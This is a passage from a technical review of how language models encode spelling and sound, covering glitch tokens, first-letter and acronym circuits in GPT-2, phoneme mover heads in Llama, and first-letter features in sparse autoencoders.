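For spelling, B would be the letters written so far, in order, and h the residual stream at the last of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe given only the written letters predicts the third letter correctly 35% of the time and the fifth 75% of the time, and that adding h raises both to 95%. The gain is 60 points for the third letter and 20 for the fifth, although the ordinary probes would score about the same on both. A second baseline could include the embedding of " token" along with the letters. Any gain over that baseline would come from what later layers add, and Hiraoka and Inui claim that later layers do add spelling information.

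Conditioning can change the conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues used it to study where RoBERTa's layers hold a word's part of speech. With ordinary probes, they found that this information fades in later layers. When they conditioned on the word's embedding, they found that only the part already in the embedding fades, while the part the model adds from context lasts into deeper layers.

Another way to rule out guessing is to ask for a letter before the model has written any. Acharya and colleagues did this with prompts such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', and probed the vector at the end of the prompt. They found a similar pattern, with a bump at about 10% of the model's depth and a second rise past the halfway point. The early bump was much the same in all 16 models, but the late rise was larger in larger models, including when the question asked for the letter at a given position.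 They again counted only accuracy above their word-only baseline, so the late signal reflects more than the word's length or its set of letters.

The late signal also depends on the question. For the last letter and for the letter at a given position, about 70% of the gain from asking a question came from asking for that particular letter. A different character question about the same word added almost nothing. The probes read the last letter better at the end of the prompt than from the word itself in phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but the reverse was true in Qwen3-0.6B.

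These results make it unlikely that next-letter guessing accounts for the whole breakthrough. They don't measure how much guessing contributes when a model spells out a token, because that is a different task. Acharya and colleagues also can't tell whether the late layers compute the letter, combine information from several tokens, or put existing information into a form a linear probe can read.

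Activation patching could separate the token's contribution from that of the letters already spelled out. The prompts "token: t o" and "tower: t o" spell out the same letters, but the next letter is K in the first and W in the second. One could run the first prompt but replace the vector at " token" with the vector at " tower" from the second. If the predicted letter changes from K to W, that information came from the token. Repeating the swap at each layer would also show when the model reads the letter from the token, since swaps after that point would no longer change the answer.

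## Glitch tokens and other vocabulary entries seen too rarely in training

Every large vocabulary contains some tokens that rarely appeared in training, so the model had little chance to learn their letters. Researchers call such a token a glitch token when the model badly mishandles it. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". In early 2023, ChatGPT answered "distribute" when users asked it to repeat that string.

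### Where these tokens come from

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different collection of text. Byte pair encoding adds any string that is frequent enough, so a string that one website repeats thousands of times can get its own entry. If that website is missing from the model's training text, the entry stays in the vocabulary but the model isn't trained on it.

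" SolidGoldMagikarp" is the name of a Reddit user who posted in r/counting, where members count upwards, one number per post. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that " davidjl" comes from the same forum, where davidjl123 led the rankings with 163,477 posts. " petertodd" is almost certainly the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, though it isn't clear why it was frequent enough to become a token. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found other odd entries that look like field names from online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline") or lines from game logs. They suggest that OpenAI chose the text for training GPT more carefully than the text for building its tokenizer.

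Byte pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. To build " TheNitromeFan", another username, the algorithm first had to create " TheNitrome", which rarely occurs without "Fan" after it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such fragments in many models. They also traced several tokens of StarCoder2, an open model for code, to single documents in the tokenizer's training text. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a Swiss German dialect, came from a document that listed Wordle solutions by dialect.

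### What training does to an unseen token

If a token never occurs in the training text, no prediction ever depends on its row in the embedding matrix, so the gradient for that row is always zero. The row can still change through weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η_t at step t and decay strength λ, the length of an unseen token's embedding after T steps is

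|e_T| = |e_0| × Π (1 − η_t λ)

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this on OLMoE, a model with public training text. The formula predicts that an unseen row shrinks by a factor of about e^26, or a few hundred billion. They found 251 rows with near-zero lengths, 250 of them between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the training text.

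The output matrix W_U behaves differently, because the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every position. If the final vector is x and the model gives token i the probability p_i, but some other token comes next, then training changes row u_i of W_U by

u_i ← u_i − η p_i x

This lowers the token's score for vectors like x. An unseen token is never the right answer, so all its updates do this. Other unseen tokens get similar updates, so their output rows come to point in a similar direction.

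In models with tied embeddings, which use one matrix for both W_E and W_U, unseen tokens keep embeddings of normal length, but those embeddings resemble one another. In models with separate matrices and weight decay, the embeddings of unseen tokens shrink towards zero. In both cases, the model receives nearly the same vector for many different strings, so it can't use that vector to work out which letters each string contains.

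### Close to the centroid, or far from it

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens by accident while sorting GPT-2's and GPT-J's embeddings into clusters. When they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same few strange strings kept appearing, even for clusters they didn't belong to. These strings lay near the centroid, the average of all the embeddings.

This is clearest in GPT-J. Its tokens lie 1.003 from the centroid on average, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 away and " davidjl" only 0.068. The 28 tokens nearest the centroid are all between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from it, so no two of them can be more than 0.13 apart.

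However, closeness to the centroid doesn't identify glitch tokens in every model. The follow-up post, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, reports that in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, the glitch tokens are mostly among the farthest from the centroid. The 20 farthest tokens lie between 3.32 and 3.34 from it, compared with an average of 1.84. In GPT2-small, " externalToEVA" is the nearest token, but "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", also on their list of glitch tokens, are among the farthest.

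Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that rarely trained embeddings stay close to their starting values, which may differ between models. The nearly equal distances also fit the explanation above, in which unseen tokens end up with similar vectors. Where these vectors lie relative to the centroid depends on how the developers initialised and trained the model.

### Failing to repeat the token

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They gave the tokens it failed on to ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. They called 241 of these "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", probably because "bsite" rarely occurs outside that word. The other 133 produced stranger answers. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and GPT-3 answered some requests with "I can't hear you" and one with "You're a jerk."

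They measured the failure more carefully by giving three models three examples of a string being repeated, followed by a new string to repeat.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings are the most useful control. They probably never appeared in the training data either, but the tokenizer splits them into familiar pieces, which the models can copy. The failures therefore come from the tokens rather than from unfamiliar text.

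The training updates offer an explanation for GPT-3's failure to repeat these tokens. A glitch token's embedding barely identifies it, so the model can't tell which string to copy, and the token's output row gives it a low score even when copying it would be right. This is simpler than the description in *The “spelling miracle”*, where Watkins writes that GPT-3 seems to try hard to avoid these tokens, wording he flags as anthropomorphic, and quotes a blog that compares its answers with the defences of traumatised patients. Watkins later found that GPT-3 can produce all of the glitch tokens with the right prompt, which fits the training explanation because a low score doesn't rule a token out.

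Answers like "I can't hear you" also make sense if the prompt amounts to a request to repeat a blank. The insults are harder to explain, but GPT-3 was trained on many online conversations, where rude replies to strange messages are fairly common.

### Detecting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo developed a method that finds such tokens in any open model that uses byte pair encoding. They call these tokens under-trained rather than glitch tokens, because many of them cause less dramatic errors than " SolidGoldMagikarp".

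1. **Check the tokenizer.** They turn each token into text and tokenize that text again. If the result isn't the same token, ordinary text can never produce it, so they set it aside. They also set aside tokens that represent only part of a character.
2. **Rank the rest.** For models with separate input and output matrices, they rank tokens by the length of the embedding, shortest first. For models with tied embeddings, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, into a reference vector u_ref. They then rank every token i by its cosine distance from that vector, 1 − cos(u_i, u_ref), smallest first.
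3. **Test the top 2%.** They use three prompts that should make any normal token very easy to predict. One shows a device that repeats its input, with many examples. Another has an assistant that repeats a phrase before explaining it. The last is just the token written over and over. If the model never gives the token a probability of 1% or more, they count it as confirmed.

They checked the method on OLMo, another model with public training data. Both indicators closely matched how often each token occurred in the training text. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 tokens they could test, 191 failed. Of these, 175 were among the 993 tokens in the top 2%, so testing only the top 2% misses about one in twelve of the tokens that fail.

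The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 175 |
| Llama2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
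| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

The first four rows are the best evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text causes the problem. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which isn't among those confirmed for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the model's training text, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but trained on different text, and its count is nearly as high as GPT-J's.

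The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different numbers of confirmed tokens, so the number also depends on the model. The 1% threshold is strict, and Land and Bartolo note that some tokens above it still cause errors. A well-trained token can also fail their prompts, for example if a model with a strong bias towards English translates the token instead of repeating it.

Land and Bartolo couldn't inspect the weights of closed models, so they asked those models to reformat a list of strings in Python code without changing any of them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens, such as " ForCanBeConverted". GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with its own problem tokens, some of which seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

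### Newer vocabularies and models

Liu, Sun and colleagues searched 291 repositories of open models for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose embeddings are close to zero. They found some in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output matrices, and in none of the 101 models with tied embeddings. Models with tied embeddings may still handle unseen tokens badly, because output updates keep those tokens' embeddings far from zero whether or not they carry useful information. Many of the affected tokens are ordinary text, such as pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1.

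*To See the Unseen* (2026) examined 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused in Gemma 3 and found that their embeddings had become nearly identical. In its experiments, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on logic problems reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols in the problems were adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. A model can therefore learn to use such tokens later, but only slowly, perhaps because it first has to learn to tell them apart.

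The choice of text still matters for newer tokenizers. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens are names of variables or parts of them, which it attributes to large code repositories that repeat the same names. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. The one that filled the rest with multi-word tokens produced far fewer glitch tokens than the one that filled it with more word pieces.

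*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two methods for detecting glitch tokens. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of suspicious embeddings, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates than Land and Bartolo. Models were asked to repeat every token in the vocabulary, spell it and give its length, and a token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's tokens and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 0.4% of the vocabulary for Llama3 8B. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition, because models often misjudge the length of ordinary tokens. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate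 of how many tokens the model hardly saw in training, but a useful measure of how often it gets basic facts about its tokens wrong.

### How GPT-3 and GPT-4 spelled glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 only to repeat the tokens, but it sometimes spelled something out letter by letter instead. The table shows some of these answers without the hyphens or quotation marks between the letters.

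| Token | What GPT-3 spelled |
|---|---|
| " strutConnector" | CATERPOOL, CATONEY, CATS, CATERROW |
| " RandomRedditorWithNo" | SANMAKERE, SANEMA, SANKANDARA |
| "SpaceEngineers" | SINGURID, SINGUARD |
| " petertodd" | NUTSANDBARKS, NUTMAN |

The answers for each token start alike, often for three letters, and then diverge. Only the answers for "SpaceEngineers" start with the right letter, so this similarity doesn't show that the model partly knows the spellings. The prompts in each row differ only slightly and contain the same embedding, so the model should favor the same first letter each time, whether or not it is right.

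Watkins later prompted GPT-3 for spellings directly, using the probability trees described in the previous section. For " petertodd", GPT-3's most probable first letter was N by a wide margin, while a smaller GPT-3 model tended to begin correctly with P. GPT-3's most probable first letter was right for about 13 (20%) of 67 glitch tokens made up only of Roman letters, well above the 4% expected from random guessing. However, GPT-3 also tended to start with I, which was the top letter in a quarter of all the trees. The list of glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins published includes seven that begin with I, so this tendency alone could explain up to about half of the correct answers.

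Other results also suggest that GPT-3 falls back on default spellings. Of the 57 glitch tokens that contain characters other than Roman letters, 32% had a tree with the alphabetical branch A-B-C-D-E-F. If the embedding has no information about what to spell, the alphabet is a reasonable prediction of what follows a request for capital letters and hyphens.

GPT-4 made a similar error with " davidjl". Willison reports that it treated the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". All three start with J, which is in the token but isn't its first letter, and all the letters of "JDL" are in the token. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that GPT-4 had learned some of the token's letters without learning their order.

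### From spelling to free text

GPT-3's attempts to spell " petertodd" sometimes turned into sentences. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat the token, one answer spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness". Watkins explains that GPT-3 predicts each letter from the ones already written, so once those stop looking like a spelling, it continues them as some other kind of text.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the text is at first 99 times as likely to be a spelling as a sentence written in capital letters with hyphens, and each new letter is five times as likely in the sentence as in the spelling. After three letters, the odds for the sentence have grown by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so the sentence is now slightly more likely. GPT-3 needn't calculate these odds explicitly, but it must respond to such evidence in some way to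 predict text well.

This rarely happens with " table". After T-A-B, the token's embedding and the letters so far both favour L. A glitch token's embedding contributes little, so the letters already written have much more influence. N-O-T could be the start of a misspelling, but it's also an English word.

Watkins also built longer messages from glitch tokens in the same way as the " Nixon" sentence, and some sound lonely or threatening. He warns that his own choices shaped the results, so the messages are weak evidence about the tokens and no evidence that GPT-3 had something to express.

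### Where partial knowledge comes from

A few occurrences in training can teach a model something about a token without teaching it the spelling. The token " gmaxwell" is the username of Greg Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer, and GPT-3's tree for it had a strong branch that spelled G-R-E-G. Only the G could come from the start of the username. GPT-3 had apparently linked the token to the man's name, which is much more common and which it could spell. For " Dragonbound", from a mobile game, GPT-3 was likely to write "devil", "demon" or "dinosaur". All three start with D, like the token, but they also fit the idea of a monster, so the D may have come from the meaning.

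GPT-3 got the first few letters of some glitch tokens right. When asked to repeat "InstoreAndOnline", it answered "Institute" or "Instruction", which both start with the correct four letters even though the token rarely appeared in its training data. This shows that under-training is a matter of degree. Researchers could test this directly with OLMo, whose training data is public, by comparing how often each token occurred with how well the model spells it.

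Models seem to learn letters partly from the ways a tokenizer splits related strings, but they learn little about glitch tokens this way. For example, " petertodd" contains "ertodd", which is also on the list of glitch tokens. If both are rare in training, the model can't use one to learn about the other.

Splitting a glitch token into familiar pieces should therefore help, and Tang and colleagues tested this without changing the models' weights. In the simplest version, they deleted the merge rules that create glitch tokens, so the tokenizer outputs smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B. But it also broke normal tokens that the tokenizer builds from glitch tokens, such as "Infrastructure", which depends on "rastructure". The overall failure rate rose in both models.

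GlitchPatch, the full method, avoids this by leaving the tokenizer alone and replacing only the glitch token's ID with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. It chooses the sequence for each glitch token by testing candidates on the model. Across ten models, it fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. This fits the nonsense-string results, since the models can handle the text but not the token that stands for it.

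Too little training may not have caused all of the failures, though, because shorter pieces also make spelling and counting easier for well-trained tokens, and Tang and colleagues selected their glitch tokens partly by those two tasks. Their example "fortawesome" is stronger evidence because the model got the meaning wrong. It described a game about building forts when the string contained a glitch token, but a library of icons when there was a space between "fort" and "awesome".

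## Attention heads that carry first letters and sounds

When Hiraoka and Inui measured attention during spelling, they averaged over all the heads in a layer, so they couldn't tell which heads move a letter to the position where the model writes it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, identified the individual heads for a simpler letter task in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

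### The acronym task

Each prompt contains an invented name and an open bracket, such as "The Cane Knee Lender (", and GPT-2 should continue with C, K and L as three separate tokens. The researchers used only nouns that the tokenizer splits right after the capital letter, as it splits " Cane" into " C" and "ane". Only 381 of 6,775 common nouns met this condition, and the researchers built 800 prompts from them. The names are so odd ("The Wreck Vibe Zipper") that GPT-2 can't have memorised the acronyms.

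This choice of words makes the task easier because the first letter of "Cane" is already a token, so GPT-2 doesn't need to know how the word is spelled. It only has to find the right letter and copy it without the space.

The researchers scored GPT-2 by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the best wrong letter. The average was 2.22. A gap of that size makes the correct letter about nine times as probable as the best wrong one (e^2.22 ≈ 9.2).

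### Where the letter is at each layer

The researchers used activation patching with three kinds of altered prompt to find the heads involved. The table shows these prompts for the third letter, L.

| What changes | Prompt |
|---|---|
| nothing (original) | The Cane Knee Lender (CK |
| the current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK |
| the previous words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK |
| the letters already written | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ |

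They patched one position and layer at a time and measured how far the logit difference fell. With "Tandem" in place of "Lender", patching the position of " L" in the early layers lowered it by as much as 5 points. From layer 8 on, the drop came instead from patching the final "K", where GPT-2 has to predict the L. Some component around layer 8 must therefore copy the letter from the " L" position to the "K" position.

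Patching single heads showed which ones do this. Four heads mattered for all three letters: 8.11 (head 11 in layer 8), 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. The researchers call them letter mover heads. Head 8.11 is the clearest case, since at the final "K" it puts most of its attention on " L". The full circuit has eight heads:

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 | copy the current word's capital letter to the end of the prompt |
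| 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about each word's capital letter to the next word's capital letter |
| 5.8, helped by 8.11 and 10.10 | bring that information to the end of the prompt |

### How a head turns " L" into "L"

What a head writes depends on two learned matrices, W_V and W_O. If a head attends only to the capital letter a, it raises the logit of an output letter b by

score(a → b) = W_E[a] W_V W_O W_U[b]

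This formula leaves out normalisation and uses only the model's weights, so the result doesn't depend on the 800 prompts. When the researchers added up the scores of the four letter mover heads, " C" raised "C" most, " K" raised "K" most, and so on through the alphabet. Together, the heads convert a capital letter with a space in front into the same letter without the space. The pattern was faint for head 8.11 alone.

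### How a head finds the right word

For the second and third letters, GPT-2 can use the letters it has already written. Changing "CK" to "BJ" lowered the logit difference more than changing the earlier words did. Both changes remove the same information, since the K in "(CK" repeats the K of " Knee".

Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 may add information to the vector at " L" that the previous word begins with K. The letter mover heads could then find " L" by matching this information with the K that GPT-2 has just written. The researchers traced both pieces of information to the end of the prompt but didn't test the matching.

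The first letter offers no such clue, so GPT-2 needs information about which capital comes first. This information doesn't seem to come mainly from the positional embedding, a learned vector that GPT-2 adds to each token's embedding to mark its place in the text. Swapping these vectors between " C" and " L" hardly changed head 8.11's attention.

The position seems to come from attention instead. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all the positions it can read, its weight on the marker at the start of the text falls as the text goes on. The marker counts as the first token, so the weight is 1/3 at " C", the third token, and 1/7 at " L", the seventh. Later heads can use this weight as a measure of position.

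To test this, the researchers swapped the marker's weights and the positional embeddings between " C" and " L" in the heads where the marker mattered. While GPT-2 was predicting the first letter, head 8.11's attention shifted from the first word to the third, and swapping the weights caused most of this shift. Swaps between neighbouring words had almost no effect, perhaps because their weights are too similar.

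### One acronym, step by step

After "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the circuit works roughly as follows.

1. In layers 1 to 4, heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 copy information about the K of " Knee" to the position of " L".
2. From layer 5, heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 bring some of this information to the final "K". The "K" itself supplies the same information more directly.
3. In layers 8 to 11, the letter mover heads attend from the final "K" to " L".
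4. They write a vector that raises the logit of "L", and GPT-2 outputs it.

### How much the circuit recovers

To test whether the circuit's eight heads were enough, the researchers replaced the output of every head with its average over all the prompts, then restored the eight one by one. With none restored, GPT-2 gave a wrong letter a higher logit than the correct one. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the third letter's logit difference from about −1 to about 2. With all eight restored, GPT-2 did as well as the complete model, or slightly better.

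The averages keep whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a capital letter should follow the bracket. So the test shows that eight heads are enough to choose the letter, but GPT-2 may need other heads to write an acronym at all.

The count of eight heads also depends on the method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), by the same researchers, describes an automatic procedure that goes through GPT-2 Small from the last layer to the first and removes each component that barely affects the output. For the third letter, a version with just two heads and all the MLPs was right 99.9% of the time on average. Those two heads were mostly among the original eight.

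Accuracy fell to 79% when the procedure could remove MLPs as well, even though patching MLPs in the original study had shown them to be irrelevant. Patching showed only that the MLPs don't carry the information about which letter to write, and the model still needs some of them to work properly.

### First letters inside whole words

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), García-Carrasco and colleagues tested the acronym circuit on words that GPT-2 receives as single tokens, as in "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ". This is a better test of spelling than using letters that are already tokens, because GPT-2 has to get the A of " Amp" from what it has learned about the token. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 again had the largest effect.

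This is the best evidence that particular heads carry the first letter of a whole token to where the model needs it. The researchers didn't test where the heads get the letter. The heads might read it from a direction in the embedding, like the first-letter directions in GPT-J, or from something the early MLPs add.

They also searched automatically for third words that make GPT-2 fail. Among 1,000 failures, words beginning with A were overrepresented about sixfold and words beginning with S about threefold. Head 10.10 contributed most to the errors, because it raised the logit of Q. The researchers don't explain why it favored Q. The head also carries information about the previous word, and Q is the previous letter in their example, so the head may sometimes copy from the wrong word.

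Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied the same kind of task in an unnamed 18-layer model at Anthropic. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they replaced the model's MLPs with a large set of interpretable features and traced how those features affect one another. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with the single token "DAG".

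Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features that promote tokens with that word's initial in the right position, and these activated features that promote "DAG". As expected, reversing the sign of a word's features weakened the features for its initial. Attention heads move the information between positions and MLPs amplify it, so MLPs play a larger role than they did in GPT-2, possibly because this model needs to combine three letters into one token.

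In this account, the three features at "Digital" respond to the word in different forms and contexts. Their connections to later features encode its first letter, and there is no separate "begins with D" feature. The method treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain how the heads find each word. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why "National" appeared to have so little influence.

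### Sounds in Llama 3.2

Rhyming, like writing acronyms, requires information about a word that its token ID doesn't contain. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe on word embeddings from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict which of 44 English phonemes, or speech sounds, each word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when trained on random embeddings.

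The 42% probably reflects memorised words or a lenient score. The 54-point gap is still large, but English sounds and letters are correlated, so a probe could get many phonemes right by detecting letters.

Each phoneme has its own row of weights in the probe, and McLaughlin and colleagues used the rows as directions. To change a word's vowel, they subtracted the direction ξ for its own vowel and added the direction μ for another:

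e′ = e + c(μ − ξ)

They then asked Llama for words that rhyme with the altered word. For "leet", Llama's suggestions changed from words with the vowel of "leet" to words with the vowel of "let" as c increased. Sometimes a third vowel appeared in between. For example, when they moved "store" towards the vowel of "let", small values of c gave words with the vowel of "leet". They show examples but no overall success rate or comparison with random directions.

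To find the head that uses this information, McLaughlin and colleagues patched each head between pairs of rhyming prompts. Llama's top answer was "keen" for "clean" and "back" for "track". Head 13 in layer 12 had an average effect of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for the next strongest head and 0.002 for the average head. They call it the phoneme mover head, and it attends from the end of the prompt to the word to be rhymed.

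Applying the logit lens to the head's output reveals tokens that sound like the word. For "plush" these included the Arabic letter for "sh", and for "clean" a Hindi token that sounds like "een". These tokens are better evidence that the head carries sound than the probe's score is, because the Arabic and Hindi scripts share no letters with English.

McLaughlin and colleagues also judged 100 runs by hand. They counted the head's output as coherent if, in their own judgement, at least five of its top ten tokens sounded like the target rhyme. Llama found a correct rhyme in 55 runs, all with coherent output, but failed in 25 others where the output was also coherent. Coherent output from this head therefore seems to be necessary for a correct rhyme but isn't sufficient.

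Two heads in layer 14 attend in nearly the same way. When McLaughlin and colleagues set the output of all three heads to zero, Llama stopped producing rhymes as single tokens. Instead, it wrote a letter followed by an ending, such as "l" and "ush" to rhyme with "plush", and not all of these answers rhymed. Restoring any one of the three heads brought back the original behaviour, so each head can substitute for the others. Without these heads, Llama seems to rhyme by spelling, though they didn't test this.

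### A vowel chart without a mouth

Phoneticians arrange vowels by whether the tongue is toward the front or back of the mouth, and whether it is high (a close vowel) or low (an open one). McLaughlin and colleagues collected the phoneme mover head's outputs for 5,742 words, found the directions in which those outputs vary most, and plotted the probe's phoneme directions along them. Front vowels fell on one side, back vowels on the other, and central vowels in between. Within each group, the vowels were mostly in order from close to open. Another direction separated voiced consonants, such as "b", from voiceless ones, such as "p".

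A few vowels were out of place, including the one in "bit". McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this could be because these vowels are often used in diphthongs. The chart is suggestive but weak evidence, because it has few points and the researchers had to rescale and shift the head's outputs to lay them over the phoneme directions.

### Telling sounds from letters

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, separated first letters from first sounds by using the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of ordinary words such as "banana" and "apple", where first letter and first sound agree. They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where a rule based on the first letter is always wrong.

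The classifier got 41 of 41 exceptions right for Llama 3.2 3B, 39 of 41 for Qwen2.5 3B and 49 of 50 for Gemma 3 1B. After its direction was projected out of the embeddings, a newly trained classifier did no better than chance on ordinary words. This is a stricter test than the one on GPT-J's letter directions, because Watkins and Bloom didn't retrain their probes after the projection.

Kim and Lee then invented tokens by drawing random vectors that resemble real embeddings, removing the component along the direction and adding back a chosen amount. When asked to translate a sentence containing such a token, the models shifted from "a" towards "an" as the amount increased. The models can't have memorised which article these tokens take, because the tokens were new.

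The direction may not encode pronunciation itself, though. Kim and Lee labeled words by how they are used with "a" and "an" in Wikipedia, so an embedding could encode that "hour" follows "an" without encoding how it is pronounced. Their models also did worse when asked directly about sounds than when choosing articles. *P-CoT* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which models pick up sound patterns from text but struggle with explicit tasks such as counting syllables.

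### Sounds and misspellings

Learning about first sounds helps models predict almost any English text, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound that follows. Since first sounds usually match first letters, this may also be one source of the letter information in embeddings.

Sound information could also cause a model to misspell words. GPT-3 spelled " align" as A-L-I-N-E. After A-L-I, the correct next letter is the silent G, but the pronunciation suggests N. If the vector at that point contains both spelling and sound information, the model may choose the letter that matches the sound. This would explain why such errors resemble those of a person spelling by ear.

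No study has tested this explanation. One could switch off the phoneme mover heads of a model that makes such mistakes and check whether the silent letters return. If they didn't, the commenter's explanation that GPT-3 learned from people's misspellings would look more likely. The two explanations could both be true, because a model can also learn how words sound from phonetic misspellings in its training text.

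### Do larger models use the same kind of heads?

There is some evidence that attention heads carry rhyme information in models with up to nine billion parameters. *What's the plan?* (2026) found two heads in Gemma2 9B that attend from the second line of a couplet to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. Researchers can steer the model towards a different rhyme by adding a vector to its activations, and replacing only these two heads' outputs with their steered versions had a similar effect. It is not known whether other models rely on so few heads. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), blocking five heads from attending to the end of the first line reduced rhyming accuracy to far below the 100% that the models had reached on the same couplets.

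The only head-level evidence for first letters comes from GPT-2 Small. *Circuit Tracing* shows that another model passes initials from words to an acronym, but it doesn't identify the heads or where they attend. No one has checked whether a phoneme mover head also carries letters. The whole-word acronym prompts would work well on a larger model, because the patching method stays the same and the letters are still hidden inside the tokens. Even if this revealed first-letter heads, other letter tasks might not have them, since letter counting, covered in a later section, appears to have no dedicated heads.

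## First-letter features in sparse autoencoders and feature absorption

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions. It produces thousands of unlabeled latents, and researchers usually work out what each one responds to by reading the texts on which it is most active. This method can't confirm a label such as "starts with S", even if all those texts are words beginning with S, because the list doesn't include the S-words on which the latent was inactive.

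First letters make it possible to find those words, because a short program can give the first letter of every token and nobody has to judge whether a latent should have been active. A linear probe trained on the same vectors shows how well a single direction can detect the letter, and its weights give a reference direction to compare with the latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ran this test on hundreds of autoencoders in *A is for Absorption*. Their co-author Bloom had worked with Watkins on GPT-J's first-letter directions.

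### Setting up the test

Each line of the prompt gives a word, the phrase "has the first letter:" and the answer, such as T for "tartan". The last line stops after the colon, so if its word is "dog", the model should answer D. Chanin and colleagues mostly used Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model that names first letters well whatever the length of the token. They took the residual stream at the word, " dog", rather than at the end of the prompt. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens that consist of English letters, and tested the probes and the latents on the other 20%.

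Most of the autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for this model. The ones in the test had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and differed in sparsity. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token (lower is sparser).

Each latent has two vectors. The encoder vector w_i determines when the latent is active, and the decoder direction d_i is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. In the simplest design, the strength of latent i on an input x is

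f_i = max(0, w_i·x + c_i)

where c_i is a learned constant. The two vectors don't have to point the same way, which turns out to be important. To find the "starts with S" latent, the researchers took the one whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity with the S probe. For most letters, one or two latents stood out clearly. A second way of choosing, by training a probe that can use only one latent, nearly always gave the same results.

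### Latents against probes

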